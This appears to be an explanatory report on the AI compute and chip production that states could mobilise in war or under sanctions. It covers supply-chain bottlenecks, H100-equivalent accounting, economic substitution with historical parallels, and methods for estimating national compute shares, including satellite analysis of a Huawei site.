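# How much AI compute and chip production states and coalitions can mobilise in war or under sanctions

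## What is mobilisable AI compute, and what does it take to produce it?

Mobilisable AI compute is the AI computing capacity that a state or coalition could direct to its chosen uses within a stated time and under a stated disruption. This capacity comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training AI models and running them (inference). The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. Private companies own most AI chips and use them for commercial work, so in a war or under sanctions a government may be able to use far less compute than is located on its territory.

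If trade stopped tomorrow, the amount of AI computing a government could use would change over time. In the first month, it would depend on the chips already installed and on whether the government could get their owners to give them up. Over a year, domestic factories could add chips for as long as their imported materials lasted. Over three years, the state might build new factories and data centres, but some of its present chips would wear out. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years.

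### From a design to a working data centre

An AI chip begins as a set of design files. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS. The main designers are the American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and China's Huawei. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide and about half of the units sold. Google came second by volume, and Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. A finished design can still be used if trade stops, so this step matters more over years than over months.

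Most chip designers own no factory, so they send their files to a foundry, a firm that makes chips designed by others. The foundry starts with a silicon disc, or wafer, usually 300 mm across. A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern on it with light, and other machines etch the pattern and alter the silicon's electrical properties. Making the densest chips economically requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method can also print dense circuits, but only through repeated exposures, which slow the factory down and raise its costs, as Epoch AI explains in its analysis of Huawei.

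A single foundry, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Most of its factories (fabs) are in Taiwan, though it is also investing in fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The market researcher TrendForce puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72% in the first quarter of 2026. That figure covers all types of foundry-made chips, so it understates TSMC's share of AI chips. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*. But those devices were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and neither company makes AI chips at close to TSMC's volume.

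The foundry then cuts the wafer into dies, some of which do not work. The share that works, called the yield, depends heavily on die size. If defects fall at random with density D, a die of area A has none with probability e^(−DA). At an illustrative density of one defect per 10 square centimetres, 67% of dies measuring 4 square centimetres would work, but only 45% of those measuring 8 square centimetres. Since half as many of the larger dies fit on a wafer, doubling the die's size cuts the number of good dies to about a third. AI processors are among the largest dies made, close to the limit of about 8.5 square centimetres that lithography machines can print in one piece, so a fab with a high defect rate gets few working processors from each wafer.

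A processor die also needs a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking ordinary memory (DRAM) dies. Three firms make most of the world's HBM. The technology news site SamMobile (2026) reports shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron, which means two South Korean companies supplied over four fifths of the market. Samsung's share was 21% a quarter earlier, so shares can shift quickly among firms that already make HBM. New firms take longer to enter. China's CXMT held 10% of the DRAM market in the same quarter, up from 4% a year before, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, but stacking the dies is a separate and difficult process, and a shortage of HBM still limits Huawei's output.

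The memory makers ship their HBM stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging. TSMC mounts them side by side with the processor dies on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM in this way. TSMC calls its version of the process CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The supply chain therefore passes through Taiwan twice, and a fab in another country cannot produce finished AI chips without a packaging plant to supply.

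Server makers mount the packaged chips on boards with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Nvidia sells some complete systems itself, most commonly a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, but firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers that contain its chips. Servers packaged by Nvidia made up about 20% of its data-centre revenue in 2023, according to one estimate cited by Epoch AI. Finally, the servers are installed in data centres, where electricity is usually the limit. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so a million such chips would need about 2 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the components in the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost roughly $53 billion in 2025, excluding the other server equipment and the data centres.

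No country has every stage of the semiconductor supply chain. Using customs data for 2022, Hillrichs and Wölfl (2025) found in *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* that China, Taiwan and South Korea accounted for about half of the world's exports of finished chips, while the United States, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands were net exporters of chipmaking equipment. Only nine countries ranked consistently among the top three suppliers of chips, materials or equipment. The customs data cannot separate AI processors from other processors, but AI chips depend on even fewer suppliers.

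### Counting in H100-equivalents

The usual unit for adding up chips of such different power is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's rated computing power as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion such operations a second and its predecessor, the A100, at 624 trillion, so one A100 is worth 0.315 H100e (624 ÷ 1,979). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 226,000 A100s in the second quarter of 2022, or about 71,000 H100e (226,000 × 0.315). Because the sales figure is uncertain, the 90% interval runs from about 55,000 to 93,000 H100e. Some estimates also weight each operation by the number of bits it handles, which usually changes the result little.

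The H100-equivalent (H100e) doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e because they do arithmetic at the same speed. This matters most in inference, where the chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly. The omission also matters more over time, because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, while the size and speed of their memory doubled about every 3.3 years. Counting only operations can also understate growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit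 computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, based on an index that includes memory and the links between chips.

H100e totals also leave out networking and software. Training a large model uses tens of thousands of chips at once, and a chip does no work while it waits for data from the others. Software limits how much of a chip's rated speed programmers can use, and Nvidia's software is far more mature than Huawei's. H100e totals are a fair guide for comparing states that use the same family of chips, but they probably overstate the usable compute of a state that runs Huawei's chips relative to one that runs Nvidia's.

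H100e can measure a stock, the chips already installed, or a flow, the chips made or imported per year. In AI the flow is large relative to the stock. The designers that Epoch AI tracks had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. Since 2024, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace holds, a state that receives no new chips for a year will lose more than half of its share of the world total, even if it keeps all the chips it had. Some sold chips are still waiting to be installed, so in a crisis the working stock will be somewhat below the sales figures.

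### The accounting identity

A single identity ties these quantities to the question about governments:

mobilisable compute = (surviving stock + imports that still arrive + domestic output) × share that has power × share the government can direct

- Surviving stock is the installed chips that still work after attack, sabotage and wear.
- Imports that still arrive are the foreign chips that reach the country after the disruption begins, whether legally or by smuggling; computing power rented from abroad belongs here too, for as long as the host country leaves the connection open.
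- Domestic output is the number of chips that factories inside the country finish in the period, expressed in H100e.
- The share that has power is the part of all these chips that stands in a working data centre with enough electricity and cooling.
- The share the government can direct is the part that law, ownership, contract or force puts at its disposal.

The last share cannot be determined solely from which chips are on a state's territory. Many large AI systems serve remote customers through cloud companies, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns against treating a machine's location as evidence of who uses it. The two shares also have to refer to the same chips. If a government controls mainly the data centres that have lost power, multiplying two national averages will overstate what it can use.

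The table below applies the identity to a hypothetical state that starts with a million H100e and can import nothing once trade stops. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Time after trade stops | Surviving stock (H100e) | Domestic output so far (H100e) | Share with power | Share the government can direct | Mobilisable compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1,000,000 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 90,000 |
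| One year | 950,000 | 150,000 | 90% | 50% | 495,000 |
| Three years | 700,000 | 900,000 | 90% | 60% | 864,000 |

In the first year, the number of chips in this state rises by a tenth, but mobilisable compute more than quintuples, almost entirely because the government gains control of chips that were already there. After that, most of the growth comes from the factories.

### The scarcest input sets the output

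Domestic output needs a rule of its own, since a chip with no memory is not a slightly worse chip but no chip at all. For each input, divide the supply by the amount that one chip needs. The smallest of the results is the number of chips that a country can make:

chips made = the minimum, over all inputs, of (supply ÷ need per chip)

Here is an illustration with invented supplies. The needs per chip follow Blackwell's layout.

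| Input | Need per chip | Supply in a year | Chips this supply allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working processor dies | 2 | 4 million | 2 million |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 8 million | 1 million |
| Packaging slots | 1 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

The country makes 1 million chips. If it doubles its supply of processor dies to 8 million, it still makes 1 million chips and has more unused dies. If it doubles its HBM instead, output rises to 1.5 million, where packaging becomes the bottleneck.

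Sales figures alone do not show which input is the bottleneck, so Epoch AI tracks advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM separately (*AI chip components documentation*). Epoch AI judges that HBM was perhaps the tightest of the three at the end of 2025. By mid-2026 the most advanced fabs were also short of capacity. TechInsights described such a shortage in June, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reported in September that the advanced processes used for AI chips were still constrained. When several inputs are short at once, increasing the supply of only one adds little to chip output.

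The rule assumes that a chip's inputs are fixed, but designers can sometimes change them. Huawei appears to have used slower memory in one of its 2026 chips because it lacks HBM. This allows it to make more chips, but the slower memory reduces their performance in a way that H100e does not measure.

### What each kind of disruption reduces

An export control is a law that bans the sale of listed goods, software or services to listed destinations or users, or requires a licence for it. A financial sanction cuts named banks, firms or people off from payment and credit. A blockade closes routes to ships or aircraft, whatever their cargo. War adds physical destruction, and each of these four reduces different terms of the identity.

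| Disruption | Surviving stock | Imports that still arrive | Domestic output | Share that has power | Share the government can direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | No direct effect | Falls for listed goods | Falls if the list covers equipment, memory or materials | Little effect | No direct effect |
| Financial sanction | No direct effect | Falls where buyers cannot pay | Falls where fabs cannot pay for inputs | Little effect at first | No direct effect |
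| Blockade | No direct effect | Falls steeply | Falls as stored inputs run out | Falls if power stations burn imported fuel | May rise under emergency law |
| War | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | May rise under emergency law |

Export controls and financial sanctions restrict the flow of new chips, so they put the target at almost no disadvantage in the first month but a large one by the third year, when rivals have multiplied their stocks. American controls on China have covered advanced AI chips broadly since October 2022, and the United States and several allies also restrict chipmaking equipment and HBM, which limits China's domestic production as well as its imports. A blockade can disrupt the power supply within weeks if the target stores little fuel. Of these disruptions, only war destroys installed chips, and it is also the most likely to lead a government to take over those that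 remain.

The same event can affect different entries in two countries' accounts. A blockade of Taiwan would reduce Taiwan's domestic output and perhaps its power supply. In the American account, it would count as lost imports, even if every American port stayed open.

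## Why does the size of an economy not settle how much it can mobilise?

A state's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year, is a poor guide to its AI compute, though analysts usually use GDP to compare the strength of states. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

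| | Share of world GDP, 2025 | Share of AI compute since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 26% | 72% |
| China | about 17% | about 10% |
| European Union | about 18% | part of the remaining 18% |
| Taiwan | below 1% | part of the remaining 18% |

The GDP shares are rounded and use market exchange rates, while Epoch AI estimates the compute shares from customs records and data on domestic production. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in local prices, China's economy is larger than America's, so the mismatch between GDP and compute is even greater. Taiwan produces less than 1% of the world's GDP, yet most of TSMC's fabs are there.

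### From national income to war potential

*War Potential of Nations* (Knorr, 1956) traced a country's latent military strength to its economic capacity, its will to fight and its government's administrative skill. In a later encyclopedia article, *Military Power Potential*, Knorr accepted national product as a rough index of how economic capacity grows. But he argued that two economies of equal size could still differ in war, because one already makes things close to what the military needs or can switch to making them sooner. Switching takes time even for an industrial power. Germany's output of combat munitions in 1939 was only a fifth of its 1944 volume.

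Knorr's scheme fits the accounting identity for mobilisable compute fairly well. Economic capacity covers the installed chips, the factories and the power supply. Will and administrative skill largely determine the share the government can direct.

Knorr thought it impossible, at least for the time being, to compute a comparable total of economic war potential for each country. Political scientists have nevertheless relied heavily on one such number, the Composite Index of National Capability. It comes from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set covering 1816 to 2022. The index combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Steel production was a reasonable proxy for arms production in 1916, but none of the six components would show that a country had lost its only supplier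 of high-bandwidth memory.

*The Power of Nations* (Beckley, 2018) objects to measuring power by gross indicators such as GDP. It proposes counting net resources, meaning a country's assets minus its liabilities, and argues that this reveals weaknesses in countries such as China. The same subtraction makes sense for compute. Some of the chips on a state's territory already run payment systems, hospitals and power grids, and a government that took them for military work would disrupt those services.

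The two world wars support the net view well. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) reports that in 1913 Britain had 46 million people with an average income of almost $5,000 (in 1990 prices). Its colonies, excluding the self-governing Dominions, had 380 million people with an average income below $700. The two total incomes were similar, but Britain could use little of the colonial income for the war because it was far away and hard to tax, and the colonial populations needed most of it to live on. Russia had the same problem at home. When manufactured goods ran short during the war, its peasants kept their food rather than selling it, so the towns went hungry while the country as a whole still had enough.

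Richer countries also converted their income to war use more effectively. In 1942 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had about twice the output of Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan, judged by 1938 figures. Over the war the Allies made 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and 4.3 times as many armoured vehicles. In Harrison's comparison of countries across both world wars, GDP per head, distance from the fighting and whether a country had a command economy together accounted for over four fifths of the variation in how far governments raised war spending in the first full year of war.

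That result rests on only 14 observations, so it could easily be due to chance. Harrison's finding on total output is weaker. GDP per head seems to explain much of the difference in wartime growth only when the calculation leaves out distance from the front, because richer countries also tended to be further away.

The Soviet Union was the poorest of the six powers that Harrison compared in the Second World War, yet it shifted resources to the military faster than any of the others. Harrison attributes this to the command economy, and above all to collective farms, which let Stalin feed soldiers and war workers first and leave the peasants with what remained. A government with enough control over its economy can therefore mobilise faster than a richer rival, though its own people suffer terribly for it.

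### Can an economy do without any single good?

The economist Mancur Olson argued that no good is strategic in itself. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he asked how Britain, which depended on trade more than any other country, got through the Napoleonic War and both world wars without famine. A rich society uses a great deal of food for pleasure and variety, even though people think of food as essential. A commentary on VoxEU quotes Olson's central claim that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury".

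Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two thirds of its calories. By 1942 German submarines and wartime demands on shipping had helped to cut food imports to half of what they had been in the war's first months. Home production made up only part of the loss, but calories per person stayed roughly constant throughout the war. After a dip at the end of 1939, food stocks never fell below their pre-war level. The government rationed the more luxurious foods but not bread or potatoes. In 1942 death rates among children and adult civilians were lower than in 1939.

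Greater self-sufficiency in food did not protect Germany from shortages in the First World War. Germany entered the war growing about 80% of its own food and Britain about 35%, yet Germany was the one that ran short.

Olson had made a similar argument about bombing a year earlier. Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. German arms production hardly changed. Many machines had been using ball bearings where plain bearings would do, and the Germans soon rebuilt the capacity they still needed at scattered sites. Olson blamed the planners' error on models that assumed fixed proportions between inputs, which meant that losing any one essential input would always cripple production in the model.

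But Olson limited the argument to cases where an economy is rich enough to have many inessential uses for the good and the enemy cuts off only part of the supply. Germany met neither condition well for fuel in 1944. It lost access to Romania's oilfields in August, and Allied bombers kept hitting its synthetic oil plants. By December, the German plan for the Ardennes offensive depended on capturing Allied fuel.

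Olson's argument partly applies to AI chips. Companies use huge numbers of them for advertising, entertainment and routine office work, so a government could lose most of its new supply and still run the systems its armed forces need, provided it could redirect the chips already installed. The argument is much weaker if the government wants to train a more capable model than its rival's, because more compute is then an advantage at every scale and there may be few inessential uses left to cut.

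### How far substitution can go with AI chips

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily other inputs can replace a scarce one. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of chips makes users cut the ratio of chips to other inputs by about 5%. If it is zero, users need inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest input limits output.

Suppose a sector produces its output with AI chips, staff, electricity and software. Chips have a weight of 0.1, meaning that they account for a tenth of its normal costs, and the supply of everything else stays the same. Economists often describe such a sector with a constant-elasticity production function. Measured against normal levels, it becomes:

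output = [w × c^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − w)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here w is the weight of chips, c is the supply of chips as a fraction of normal, and σ is the elasticity. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to c^w, and if σ is zero, output equals c when chips are scarce. For a 90% fall in chips, a weight of 0.1 and an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents are −1, so output is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9), or 53% of normal.

| Elasticity | Output after a 20% fall in chips | Output after a 90% fall in chips |
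|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 18% |
| 0 | 80% | 10% |

Even a little substitution prevents nearly all of the loss from a mild cut, but a low elasticity of substitution gives almost no protection against a severe one. At an elasticity of 0.2, the sector loses 82% of its output after the severe cut, compared with 90% if no substitution is possible. At the same elasticity, the loss would be 68% if chips made up 1% of costs instead of 10%.

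The right elasticity depends on the output. It is close to zero for making AI chips but probably higher for using them, since a logistics office, for example, can go back to older software or hire more clerks.

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) stress in *The Power of Substitution* that whole economies adapt more easily than single production processes. A factory may be unable to replace an input, but its customers can switch to another product or import the finished good. They suspect that industry managers expect disaster from a shortage partly because they wrongly extend what is true of their own machines to the whole economy. Similarly, a data centre cannot run without chips, but its users can sometimes rent computing power abroad.

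### Why elasticity rises with time

Elasticity also grows with the time people have to adjust, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Moll and colleagues give the example of a glass furnace, which a firm probably cannot switch from gas to fuel oil overnight but may well convert within months. In the first weeks of a chip shortage, a company can do little more than drop its least valuable work. Within a year, its engineers could rewrite software for other processors and compress models so that each answer takes less arithmetic. Chip designers need even longer to build new products around the components they can get.

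If these adjustments raised the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5, output after the 90% cut would recover from 18% to 53% of normal without any new chips. But unrestricted rivals would keep adding chips, so a state could recover much of its output and still fall further behind them.

### The German gas dispute

Germany is a recent test case for forecasts based on substitution. In 2021 it bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Rüdiger Bachmann and co-authors estimated that losing this gas would reduce Germany's output by 1% to 3% in the first year, compared with no cut-off.

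One of their calculations starts from gas imports, which cost about 1.2% of national spending. Suppose imports fell by 30% and gas became so expensive that its share of spending quadrupled to 4.8%. The average of the two shares is 3%, and multiplying it by the fall in imports (0.36 in natural logarithms) gives a loss of about 1% of national spending. The harder gas is to replace, the more its price and its share of spending would rise, so the share reflects how serious the bottleneck is.

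Critics expected a much larger loss. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations estimated it at 6% to 12%, with the highest figures coming from Tom Krebs and the consultancy Prognos. Michael Hüther, who heads an industry-financed research institute, warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models, and the government kept importing.

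Russia then cut the gas supply itself, reducing the flow through Nord Stream 1 from June 2022 and stopping it on 31 August. German GDP still grew by nearly 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Gas consumption fell by about 20% between July 2022 and March 2023. Production of energy-intensive goods such as chemicals and glass dropped by up to a fifth, but total industrial production declined only slightly, because firms imported the goods that needed the most gas to make.

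The optimists' forecast was clearly closer to what happened. Moll and colleagues are defending their own side's forecast, but Tarek Hassan also judged, in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), that events had borne it out. GDP growth does not directly measure the loss, because nobody can observe what Germany would have produced with Russian gas. Even so, a 12% loss would mean that the economy would have grown by around 12% with the gas, which is not credible.

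Timing is harder to judge, because Germany kept buying Russian gas for five months after some had wanted an embargo to begin. Moll and colleagues calculate that without those purchases, storage would have been about 25% full at the end of the winter instead of 65%. Hassan also said that good policy was key. Such forecasts assume that prices still reflect scarcity and reward saving, and a government can easily destroy those incentives with price caps or badly designed subsidies.

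Moll and colleagues see lessons in Germany's loss of Russian gas for a crisis over China and Taiwan, but the two cases differ in how much of the lost supply could be replaced. Norway and exporters of liquefied gas could replace much of what Russia had sold, so Germany had to adapt to using a fifth less gas. With an elasticity of substitution of just 0.05 and a weight of 1% for gas, their model predicts that a cut of that size would reduce output by 2.7%. On the same assumptions, a 90% cut would reduce output by 87%. A country that lost access to TSMC would be much nearer the second case, since no other foundry has comparable capacity to sell.

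### What a large economy still buys

GDP matters more the longer a disruption lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the components in the main American designers' AI chips cost $53 billion in 2025, excluding servers, buildings and power stations. That is about 0.2% of American GDP but about 6% of Taiwan's. Taiwan can support its fabs because TSMC sells to the whole world. If trade stopped, the United States or China could still finance a chip industry from its own economy, but Taiwan could not. A large economy also has more electricity to divert from other users to data centres.

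Wealth also lets a country survive its mistakes. In 1917, new munitions factories in Germany sat idle because they lacked coal and workers. In 1942, American officers complained that the country would soon have tanks without guns and guns without sights. Both governments had expanded production without regard to the scarcest input. Harrison argues that the waste helped destroy Germany's ability to supply its armies but did the United States little harm.

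Harrison's argument for wealth assumes that a war lasts long enough for larger resources to count. The Axis powers planned for short campaigns, and until 1941 they were mostly right to do so, since France fell before the Allies could bring their greater resources into use. Harrison also doubts that the pattern of 1914 to 1945 holds after the invention of nuclear weapons, which allow a small rich state or a large poor one to acquire devastating force for a few billion dollars. There is no equally cheap way to acquire AI compute. But even a rich state that has lost access to ASML's EUV machines cannot buy them elsewhere, and developing its own could take longer than the war.

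## How much AI compute does each state have now, and how is it counted?

By mid-2026 the United States probably had somewhat more than 20 million H100e of AI compute within its borders. China had about 3 million, and all other countries together had 5 to 6 million. These totals are rough because nobody has a full list of the world's AI chips and most companies do not publish how many they own. Researchers rely on indirect evidence such as company accounts, customs records and satellite images. Published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things.

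### What the sellers' accounts show

Chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, but listed companies have to report their revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI uses revenue to estimate the number of chips sold. For Nvidia and AMD, it estimates the revenue from each chip model and divides it by the model's average price. For example, AMD's chief executive said that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024. One of these, the MI300X, sold for roughly $10,000 to $15,000, so $1 billion would have bought between 67,000 and 100,000 of them. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated performance gives a total in H100e. Because the prices and the mix of models are uncertain, Epoch AI repeats the calculation with many plausible values and reports the median and a range.

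Estimates for other chip designers use different evidence. Google gets its chips through Broadcom, so the estimate for Google starts from Broadcom's reported AI revenue. The estimate for Amazon starts from two data centre campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, which together hold about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips. Because You and colleagues judge that this is about half of all Trainium2 chips in use, they put the total at about 2.5 million. The total would be 3.3 million if the campuses held 40% of the chips, and 2.2 million if they held 60%. The estimate for Huawei combines outside analysts' figures.

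The result is a world total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Such estimates change as the data improve and new quarters are added. When Epoch AI first released its database in January 2026, the total was just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

The main weakness of sales data is that they do not show where the chips went. They also include chips that are not yet in operation, because a designer may record a sale as soon as it delivers chips to a server assembler.

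### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by dividing the chips sold among their buyers, using sellers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of those came from chips Google designs itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024.

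Companies based in China owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies did. That figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to customers in mainland China. It leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it does not measure how much the Chinese government owns.

The buyers' shares are often the least certain part of the calculation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports significant uncertainty about how many Nvidia chips most of the big cloud companies bought before 2024. A developer or an outside investor may also own part of a data centre that Epoch AI attributes to a technology company. Epoch AI cannot identify the individual buyers of a sizeable minority of the chips.

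### Following chips through customs

Customs records come closer to showing where chips are. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026), explains that Epoch AI can trace almost all advanced AI chips from Taiwan because they are packaged there. Epoch AI adds an estimate of the chips that China makes for itself. This method produced the figures of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, which cover chips supplied between 2022 and June 2026.

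The US share of each year's new compute rose from 60% to 63% in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China received 18% of the chips. If those chips supplied 10% of the computing power, they were on average about half as powerful as the chips that went elsewhere.

Customs records can give the wrong location for chips that travel through another country. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. A researcher relying on the Malaysian records would place about $3.2 billion of servers in the wrong country. Smugglers may also keep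 goods out of both sets of records.

The customs total also counts every chip delivered since 2022, including those that have since failed.

### Adding up known clusters

Another approach is to list individual AI supercomputers, also called clusters, and add up their capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* did this for systems known by early 2025. It used web searches, company announcements and existing lists of supercomputers to identify systems and their chips, owners and locations. It left out any system that, when it began operating, had less than 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine. The United States had about 75% of the total performance in the data set and China had 15%.

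The data set covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and the coverage was uneven. It included few of Google's chips, because Google uses most of them internally and says little about where they are. Chinese systems were also particularly hard to cover. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about Chinese systems is public.

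According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), a newer list of the largest data centres had more than 60 sites in July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e. Only three of the top 60 were in China. Liang describes this capacity as roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which would put the world total at about 44 million H100e. That total looks high, because chip designers would have sold roughly 30 to 33 million H100e by the end of June if sales had kept growing at their recent pace. One possible explanation is that the 12 million includes sites still under construction, which are on the same list.

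### How a ranking put the United Arab Emirates second

Counting planned sites alongside working ones can produce badly misleading rankings. For example, TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a widely copied ranking based on Epoch AI's cluster data, puts the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second in the world.

| Country | AI compute in the ranking (H100e) | Power capacity in the ranking |
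|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 19.8 GW |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 6.4 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 2.4 GW |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 3.0 GW |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.0 GW |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 GW |
| China | 0.4 million | 0.3 GW |

TRG Datacenters credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025. It also lists about 188,000 AI chips for the UAE, so each chip would have to be as powerful as 123 H100s. The best chips on sale in 2025 matched only a few H100s each. The power figure does not fit either, because it works out at about 280 watts per H100e, while an H100 draws up to 700 watts before cooling and other equipment are counted.

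TRG Datacenters almost certainly counts planned sites, though it does not say whether it does. The cluster data it used list planned systems as well as working ones, some dated as late as 2030. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would account for most of the UAE's 6.4 gigawatts. The chip count is probably so low because announcements of future sites often give their power but not their number of chips.

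The same error lowers China to seventh place, behind India. Little is known about China's planned clusters, so counting announced plans favours countries that announce more of them.

### Estimating one site from satellite images

Satellite images can show whether a site exists and is running. Ben Cottier's November 2026 study for Epoch AI used them to examine Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The study estimated that the site has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

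Epoch AI's record, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100e and the power for its computing equipment at 170 megawatts. If that capacity is 7% of Colossus 2's, Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e.

The analysts first checked each building for cooling equipment on the scale that AI chips need, and found it in the western and southern zones of the campus but not in the northern one. Then they looked for signs that each building was in use. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in satellite images, and working cooling towers can give off visible vapour. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts did not count it. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so they counted it.

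| Date | Change at Horinger | Total compute (H100e) | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First AI building in operation | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Second building in operation | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Third building in operation | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Fourth building expected | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 | Fifth building expected | 141,000 | 351 MW |

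Satellite images do not show which chips are inside the buildings, so the analysts combined a model of the cooling equipment with company statements and evidence about which chips Huawei had available. The results still depend heavily on assumptions. The fifth building, for example, can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, and the analysts assumed that 76% of its racks would be in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district. They expect the resulting 76,000 chips to add 37,000 H100e, or about half an H100 each. If the building were full, it would add about 49,000 H100e.

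The gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger shows how much further American companies have gone in concentrating chips at one site, which makes it easier to train a very large model. It doesn't measure the gap in total compute between the two countries, because Horinger's 81,000 H100e is a small part of China's total.

### Why the national shares differ

| Method | United States | China | What it counts | Latest data |
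|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and production records | 72% | about 10% | Where chips supplied since 2022 ended up | June 2026 |
| Ownership estimates | 71% for five firms alone | just over 5% | Who bought the leading chips, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 |
| Known clusters | about 75% | 15% | Where large, publicly known systems are | Early 2025 |

The three American figures agree largely by coincidence. The 71% is the share owned by five companies, which have some of their data centres abroad, and it leaves out other American owners such as SpaceX. The 72% and the 75% both measure compute located in the United States, but they cover different periods. In the years before the cluster study, the United States received only 60% to 63% of new compute according to the customs figures, well below the study's 75%. The study's figure is probably higher because it leaves out small systems,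 and American companies own many of the biggest ones.

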